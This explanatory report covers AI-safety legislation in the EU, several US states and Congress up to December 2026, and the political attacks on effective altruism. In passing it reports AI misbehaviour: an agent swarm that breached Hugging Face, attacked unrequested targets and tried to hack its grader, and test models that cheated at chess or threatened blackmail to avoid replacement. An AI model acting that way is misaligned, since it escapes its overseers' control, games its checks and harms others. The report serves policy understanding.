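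CEPS, a Brussels think tank, was relieved that the EU's AI Act did not mention human extinction, which Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had alluded to in a 2023 speech. Its paper *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) concluded that alarmism had not swayed the regulators. That is true of the binding articles, but the act's preamble lists loss of control and models that copy themselves among the risks to consider, alongside bias and disinformation.

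The voluntary code of practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who led the drafting. In Europe, the fear of catastrophe is therefore easier to find in the guidance, where specialists had the most say, than in the articles that politicians negotiated.

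CEPS also wrote that longtermists want the opposite of an AI Act with concrete rules for today. The Future of Life Institute is a counterexample, since it spent years campaigning for the act to cover more.

### The bill with an extinction group behind it

SB 1047 has the clearest link to the fear of extinction. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. In California an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group that had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. The other two were Encode Justice, which began as a youth campaign against biased algorithms, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality.

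The risk of human extinction was part of the official case for California's SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis that staff wrote for legislators in June, opens with a letter in which employees of AI companies warn of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The analysis recommends the bill as a strong framework for overseeing that risk.

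The bill itself was more modest. It dealt with "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
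- other harm of comparable gravity

Before training a large model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk remained unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to find out which customers meant to train such a model.

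The penalties depended on how much the model's computing power cost. At $100 million, the lowest cost the bill covered, a first violation could bring a penalty of $10 million and a later one $30 million. The attorney general could seek these penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener had softened the bill before it reached Newsom. Under the June version, a developer's safety plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The August version required only that the developer take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. This change would leave a company less exposed to liability if it took sensible precautions and still had an accident. The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, Fortune (2024) reported.

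*The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, complained that developers would have to prove that nobody could ever use their product to cause disaster. Even the June version of the bill did not require that, because it referred throughout to unreasonable risk. The magazine's objection to the bill's vagueness was better, since nobody knew what would count as reasonable care with such a new technology and companies would have had to guess.

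#### What campaigners wrote on their own

Reason magazine compared SB 1047 with the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted in 2024. The draft shows what some safety campaigners wanted when they wrote a bill themselves. According to Reason, which is openly hostile to the act, it would have created a federal agency to issue permits for AI development and halt research if a model proved too capable. The agency's head could have shut down the whole frontier industry for six months. In an emergency declared by the president, the agency could have seized hardware and occupied buildings. Buying or selling even one high-performance chip without the right form would have been a crime.

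No member of Congress had agreed to introduce the act when the magazine wrote about it. SB 1047 did not include permits, a register of chips or a power to close the industry. Its closest equivalent to a permit was a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but the developer would have been the first to judge the risk. The bill therefore lacked the most drastic demands even before Californian legislators began to negotiate.

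### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting or for important decisions.

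Newsom still agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wanted a law based on better evidence. The bill's sponsors promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working for AI safety legislation.

Newsom asked three people to lead a group of experts: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their report came out in June 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes it at length. The experts advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already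 do with, say, a search engine. They recommended disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. They compared AI companies with tobacco firms, which had known that smoking was linked to lung cancer and concealed it.

Wiener put much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto.

| Demand | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
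|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required and published, but each company decides what to promise |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Only employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Public computing cluster for research | Planned | Planned, if the state finds the money |
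| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Included | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped |
| New state board for frontier models | Included | Dropped, though the Department of Technology advises on definitions |

The provisions that survived are mainly duties to disclose information, and nearly everything that would have let the state, an auditor or a court stop a dangerous model was dropped. The heavy emphasis on transparency in Newsom's report explains part of this change. It doesn't explain why audits were dropped, because they fitted the experts' call for independent evaluation.

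The Assembly committee's staff list the changes that Wiener made "to address opposition concerns", including removing audits that would have begun in 2030, cutting the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and taking contractors out of the whistleblower clause. The revenue at which the heavier duties begin rose from $100 million to $500 million. The opponents were business groups such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. This is unusually good evidence that industry influenced the text, because an official document records which clauses changed and why.

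Newsom's main complaint when he vetoed SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, yet SB 53, which he later signed, is narrower still. It keeps the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. His own experts had advised against thresholds based on the size of the developer, since small firms can build powerful models, and the business groups quoted this advice against SB 53. If the neglect of small models had been what decided the veto, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 too. The burden on companies probably mattered more to him, though his experts' support must also have made SB 53 easier to sign.

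#### How much of the fear is left?

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

1. by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
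2. by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
3. by "evading the control" of its developer or user

The first clause could have come from military concern about terrorism, and much of the second from police concern about crime. The third is closer to what AI safety researchers fear, and so are two more provisions. One requires large developers to explain how they would handle a model that gets round oversight inside the company before any customer has used it. The other requires them to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, even if nobody gets hurt. These provisions make little sense unless someone thinks a model might one day work against its developers.

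The committee's staff described experiments in which models had cheated at chess or threatened blackmail to avoid being replaced, and they cited the extinction statement. But they also called loss of control one of the "less-established risks", on which experts disagree, and quoted a warning that measures might prove useless if taken early but impossible if delayed.

SB 53 is also narrower in practice than its definitions suggest. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report an incident like the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, because the bill covered models that did things no user had asked for. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A break-in that hurt nobody would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.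 The early warnings that people afraid of a catastrophe would most want to hear about may therefore go unreported.

Enforcement is weak as well. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the attorney general will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and his own suspicions. The law forbids companies to break their published frameworks or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but a company can easily keep to a framework that promises little.

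The coalition behind SB 53 was wider than effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was no longer a sponsor, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, had joined the other two sponsors. Redwood Research, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Center for AI Policy, whose own bill would have required much more, registered their support. So did Anthropic, the state's federation of labour unions, an ironworkers' council, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Ironworkers and existential-risk researchers may have had quite different reasons for wanting companies to disclose what they know.

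### New York and Illinois borrow the wording

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

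Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She had objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced New York's definitions with California's and removed the ban on release. They also cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the final act omits the audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

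Hochul's reason was fair, since a company that works in both states benefits from a single set of definitions, but it doesn't explain everything that was cut. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

New York kept two provisions that California lacks. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, and the state is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme at the companies' expense. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets this office write rules and consider asking for further reports. Large developers must register with it or pay $1,000 a day. The office may matter more than the size of the fines,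 because it gives some officials the job of reading what companies send in.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law on the same template. The law's definition of catastrophic risk repeats California's almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 deaths and a billion dollars in damage and the scenario of a model that evades control, so the reasons for choosing 50 deaths have to be sought in California.

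The new element is an old demand. Large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year from 2028, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes into some detail:

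- The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and its fee may not depend on what it finds.
- It must have experience of working with specialists in the safety of frontier models.
- It can read everything reasonably necessary, including passages that the company has removed from its public documents.
- The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a company has disclosed what it should and kept its own promises, so a company with a weak safety plan could pass. Audits still address the weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation saw in SB 53, because an outsider will examine the evidence without waiting for a leak. NYU Stern reports that the technology lobby fiercely opposed the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the opposition.

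### Most AI laws are about something else

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. Only California and New York passed laws that year on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's law, SB 53, was one of more than a dozen new AI laws in the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

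Another of them, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to plan for conversations about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Parents who blamed chatbots for the deaths of their teenage children had campaigned for rules like these. New York passed laws on chatbots and on disclosing synthetic media, as MultiState notes. Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates and banned AI therapy without a licensed professional. In the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed two laws to protect performers from deepfakes of themselves, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* (2024).

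Some of this legislation is older than the public alarm about extinction. California passed a law against election deepfakes in 2019, and Illinois has regulated the use of AI to judge video job interviews since 2020. Actors, parents, civil rights groups and candidates for office wanted these laws, and they could usually point to someone AI had already hurt.

A count of laws is a crude measure because it gives a resolution to set up a study group the same weight as SB 53. It also understates the importance of the frontier laws, which apply to the most powerful companies and which other states copy. But the count does show that effective altruists are not behind most American AI laws. If every group they fund had closed in 2022, most of these laws would probably still exist.

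### Setting the agenda and setting the text

Groups worried about catastrophe did much to get frontier laws onto the agenda. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored the first big state bill, and the veto of that bill led directly to the experts' report and SB 53. RAND reportedly helped with the executive order, and the Future of Life Institute asked Europe early on to regulate general-purpose models. Events also helped, above all the release of ChatGPT, as did politicians like Newsom who already thought the danger was real. But without these groups, it is hard to see why a state legislature in 2024 would have written a law for models that, as the committee's staff admitted, were not yet known to exist.

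People who feared an AI catastrophe had much less control over what the laws say. The scope and definitions come from their concerns, though they refer to 50 casualties rather than the loss of all humanity. The central duty, to adopt and publish a safety framework, comes from the companies. AGORA's text of SB 53 includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had already done this voluntarily. The law makes the practice compulsory and extends it to any rival that had not followed it. Where a clause would have cost companies substantial money or seriously restricted them, their trade associations usually got it weakened or removed.

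Weiss-Blatt and colleagues predicted in May 2024 that extreme talk about AI "can motivate policymakers to propose and adopt stringent rules". They were right that stringent rules would be proposed. SB 1047 was fairly stringent, and the Center for AI Policy's bill was far more so, but neither became law. No American state has yet adopted a licensing requirement, a pause or a ban on releasing dangerous models. Illinois has come closest to restoring one of the stronger demands, but its first audits are more than a year away.

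## What happened when alarm about AI reached Congress in 2026?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the dangers of frontier models, although alarm about them in Washington was greater than ever. Two House members had published a long draft bill in June, and senators were already negotiating when company heads called for a slowdown in September. The alarm brought these bills attention and new allies but didn't settle a dispute over state laws, and the midterm election left little time to resolve it.

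### A draft from before the emergency

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. Two more members of each party joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge catastrophic risk, guard their model weights, respond to serious incidents and handle a model that gets around oversight inside the company.

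Much of this resembled California's SB 53, including the revenue threshold and the casualty and damage figures that define a catastrophe. The penalty was stiffer, at up to $1 million a day.

The draft would also pre-empt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. This clause caused most of the later trouble. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and pre-empting it.

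Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the draft turned a federal floor, which lets states add stricter rules, into a ceiling, which doesn't. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

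Anthropic took a position between the two sides. In its proposal for a federal law, it accepted pre-emption only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state laws they replaced, The Decoder reported. It also wanted the government to be able to block risky models, which went further than any state law.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill kept the three-year pre-emption.

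### Rogue agents and worried employees

The first federal restrictions of the year came from the executive branch. The Trump administration opposed new AI laws but used existing ones to hold back models. In early June President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. By late July his administration had spent two months restricting models "with few rules or transparency", Fortune (2026) reported. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

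OpenAI's agents then breached Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for a slowdown, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm also tried to hack the program that graded its work. Dario Amodei concedes that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

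This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, but Amodei is more credible for admitting that Anthropic had similar, less severe incidents.

Congress reacted strongly only in September. In the second week of the month, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk, and Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that until that weekend, debate about AI in Washington had mostly concerned data centres and their electricity. Two days later Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, was calling for slower development.

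The Senate had been on a five-week break, so nobody knows how senators would have reacted to the breach alone, without hearing from insiders. Once they were back, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited the breach in a letter to congressional leaders, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger to computer networks.

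### What the senators were negotiating

The Senate bill with the best prospects belonged to John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, was working on it with them. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week.

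The negotiators had not published a text. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised the same plan. It had three main parts:

- **A duty of care.** AI companies would have to take reasonable precautions against harm, and the commerce secretary could ask them for proof.
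- **A power to block.** The federal government could stop the release of a model it considered unsafe.
- **Pre-emption.** The federal act would override state AI laws.

Courts usually apply a duty of care after an accident, when they decide whether the defendant was careful enough. The Senate plan would have let a federal official make that judgement before anything had gone wrong. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, combined a similar duty with a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but it would have left the first judgement to the developer. The Senate plan, which senior Republicans were negotiating, would have given the federal government more power over releases than SB 1047 would have given California.

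In return, companies would have had a single set of national rules. The value of this bargain depended on details outsiders couldn't see, such as who would decide that a model was unsafe and which state laws would be overridden. If the override covered Illinois's yearly audits, for instance, it could abolish them before the first one in 2028. Thune wanted a "light touch", and OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

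### The rival bills

Other members had their own bills. This account of them draws mainly on Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would require | Department in charge | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | Commerce | Introduced in the House in July |
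| Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Duty of care, with a power to block unsafe models | Commerce | Still under negotiation at the end of September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | A federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Energy | Introduced in the Senate, with its sponsors asking for a vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | A way for people to shut down powerful models, and a federal power to order it | Homeland Security | In the House, with Lieu seeking support |

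Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and he wanted "a little more process around it". His bill would therefore partly turn an existing practice into a legal duty, much as SB 53 did with the companies' voluntary safety frameworks.

In 2024 Lieu had wanted to know exactly which harm a law would prevent, but by 2026 he was promoting a kill switch. The Hugging Face breach gave him a concrete example, although a kill switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the agents haven't copied themselves elsewhere.

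Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas supported the most drastic proposal, a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that some lawmakers answered Amodei's essay by demanding such a ban and new liability laws. Sanders also wanted to pause advanced AI. A ban would be harder to write than the other bills, because legislators would have to define a system that doesn't yet exist. Superintelligence is usually defined as AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, but a developer can't measure that until it has built the system, so regulators would probably need to use a proxy such as training compute.

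Roll Call reported in mid-September that no AI bill seemed to have enough support to advance. AI bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### Two letters on 16 September

On 16 September ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked their leaders for an urgent response. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) quotes them as calling the summer's incidents "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". They asked leaders to "carefully and urgently" advance the dozens of bipartisan AI bills that House committees had already approved, along with others, but didn't unite behind one bill. Obernolte signed, although he had told Axios two days earlier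 that he doubted whether extra weeks in session would help.

The same day twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate. Their letter, which ARI (2026) published, described the most advanced systems as posing "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for three things as a minimum:

1. Government, not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
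2. Independent evaluators should have to examine both the models and the way companies develop them.
3. Federal law should be a floor, leaving states free to go further.

Several signatories worked on AI safety, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. But Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed too. The individual signatories included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

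The demands were much milder than the description of the danger. Bourgon's institute wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, yet he signed a letter that didn't even ask for a pause. This may be because a wide coalition tends to settle on what its most cautious members can accept. The coalition's breadth also makes the letter poor evidence that a small circle of donors dictated the demands, because a consumer group has its own reasons to want outside tests and strong state laws.

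The third demand put the coalition in conflict with the Senate plan. Some of the most alarmed people in the debate would not accept a federal law on just any terms, even though the talks they were addressing seemed the most likely to produce one that year.

### Why the talks had stalled by 29 September

On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Any markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait until the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. The bill faced four obstacles, some more important than others.

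#### The president

Trump had called the danger a hoax and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, largely agreed, telling reporters that AI companies could police themselves. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Republicans had little reason to spend time on a bill that Trump would veto.

The Senate negotiators kept talking despite Trump's outburst. Thune said the same day, "Guardrails there make sense to me", and Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, openly disagreed with the word "hoax". Three days before the outburst, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had already reported a dispute over how far the bill should go, so the outburst didn't start it. But Trump's general dislike of regulation was well known and may have limited what Republicans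 would offer from the beginning.

#### State laws

Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Republicans needed support from Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed both a light-touch approach and letting a weak federal standard pre-empt, or override, state laws. This linked the two main arguments, over how strict federal rules should be and whether they should pre-empt state laws. A stricter federal standard would have made pre-emption easier for Democrats to accept but lost Republican votes, and a looser one would have had the opposite effect.

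This obstacle explains better than the other three why senators had no agreed text. It had been a problem since June, and it divided people who agreed about the danger.

#### Committees and departments

Cantwell was not part of the negotiations, although the bill would have had to go through her committee. The bills also put different departments in charge. Trahan argued for Commerce because its work would be "out in the open", unlike that of the national-security agencies. On the day the talks stalled, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Divided responsibility probably slowed Congress down, but neither Cruz nor Klobuchar has publicly blamed it for the stalemate.

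#### The calendar

Senators returned from their break on 14 September, and the House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote in the time left. On 15 September, amid the alarm, Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by the next morning the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut".

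The calendar alone can explain why nothing passed in September, because even popular bills rarely get through both chambers in a fortnight. But House leaders did plan a vote that week on another AI issue. The Ratepayer Protection Act aims to stop communities from paying more for electricity because of data centres. Voters could already see that cost on their electricity bills, and Republicans wanted to show them a response before the election.

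### After the midterms

In November Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). This weakened the case for a deal in the lame-duck session, because Democrats who disliked pre-emption could now wait until January, when they would run the committees.

By 19 November, the House had a second plan, an outline of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The outline proposes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government would also get emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

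The plan differs most clearly from the FRONTIER Act in leaving states free to act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. The September talks had lost Democratic support over pre-emption, but Maloy, a Republican, joined Democrats in leaving it out of this plan. The sponsors had not yet written the bill, and Beyer said they were asking experts for comments.

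On the same day, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. He asked for a plan on the first day and suggested a select committee on AI with its own powers and resources. He wrote first about young people's jobs, energy bills and farmers' water, then about war, blackouts and terrorism (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wanted senators to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors.

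Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate. He also wanted mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). By 4 December, the party had not settled on one bill (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

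On 30 November, Amodei made his own suggestions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. He still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

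Demands from inside the industry had grown quickly. In July, employees and executives of several companies had asked the government to support work on the tools for a slowdown, which they said the world lacked. By the end of November, the head of one of those companies was asking Congress to put speed limits into law.

Democrats will still need Republican help. Hickenlooper thought his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills require, and Trump will keep his veto.

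### Does this look like a panic?

Solender called the mood in Congress an "AI panic". Within about a week of the employees' warnings, legislators had written urgent letters, revived old bills and announced a new caucus. The ten House members wanted their leaders to act at once but left open which bills they should pass. Solender also observed that the parties now cooperate mainly in response to crises, citing the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that followed the pandemic and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

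The history of the bills fits a panic less well, because work on them began before the September fear that some critics say produced them. Thune and Klobuchar had worked on theirs since the previous Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs in 2025, and Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft before the Hugging Face breach. Most of the provisions were also narrow. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would mainly require a handful of companies to explain themselves, submit to audits and report accidents.

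Congress is slow to act on nearly everything, so its failure to pass an AI law doesn't show that its members were calm. The coalition's refusal to trade away state laws is better evidence about the level of alarm, since people desperate for any law would have been more willing to accept the terms on offer.

The text of a proposal is a better guide to whether it is a panicked response than the speed of its progress. Audits and incident reports would be useful even if the danger turned out to be modest, whereas a power to shut models down or a ban on a kind of research needs a stronger justification. Hickenlooper's suggested ban on recursive self-improvement looks most like a panicked response. He gave it half a sentence and didn't define what it would forbid. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement is already starting to happen across the industry, so a ban would have to separate the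 forbidden kind from engineers' everyday use of AI to improve AI.

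## Why did opponents of AI regulation make effective altruism their target?

Opponents of AI regulation attack effective altruism partly because its donors fund much of the work on AI catastrophe, and partly because it makes a convenient enemy. Large majorities of Americans want some regulation of AI, and few politicians would want to campaign against them. Effective altruists, by contrast, are a small, mostly left-leaning group. Some of them worry about the welfare of shrimp, and their most famous donor was once Sam Bankman-Fried, who received a 25-year sentence for fraud. Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI "before it hardens into legislation".

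### From an investor's essay to the White House

In June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the alarm about AI a moral panic and belief in AI risk a cult, and said some experts were paid to be "doomers".

That November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had held posts at organisations linked to effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in an article for The Information, a technology news site. Altman was back within five days. For those few days people with ties to the movement had real power over a leading AI company, but no one has shown that they had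 such power over a government.

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, took the argument to Washington as President Trump's adviser on AI. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A few donors linked to effective altruism have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI.
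2. The groups they pay for spread frightening claims about "Godlike" AI.
3. In China 83 percent of people think AI does more good than harm, but in the United States only 39 percent do.
4. So "propaganda money" has turned Americans against AI.

Sacks took the sum from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, and it is about right, though much of it paid for technical research. The comparison with China is far weaker evidence, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides American philanthropy, including economic growth and censorship. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which contains the same two figures, gives 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. The Dutch were more pessimistic than the Americans, though nobody has attributed their pessimism to a campaign aimed at Washington.

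Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI, such as cheating, bias and lost jobs, differ from the ones the billionaires talk about. The polls support him. Weiss-Blatt considers the field a "top down" movement because so many of its groups share the same few donors. Shared donors are good evidence of shared priorities, but several hundred laboratories, charities and blogs could have the same donors without taking instructions from them.

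### The campaign of September 2026

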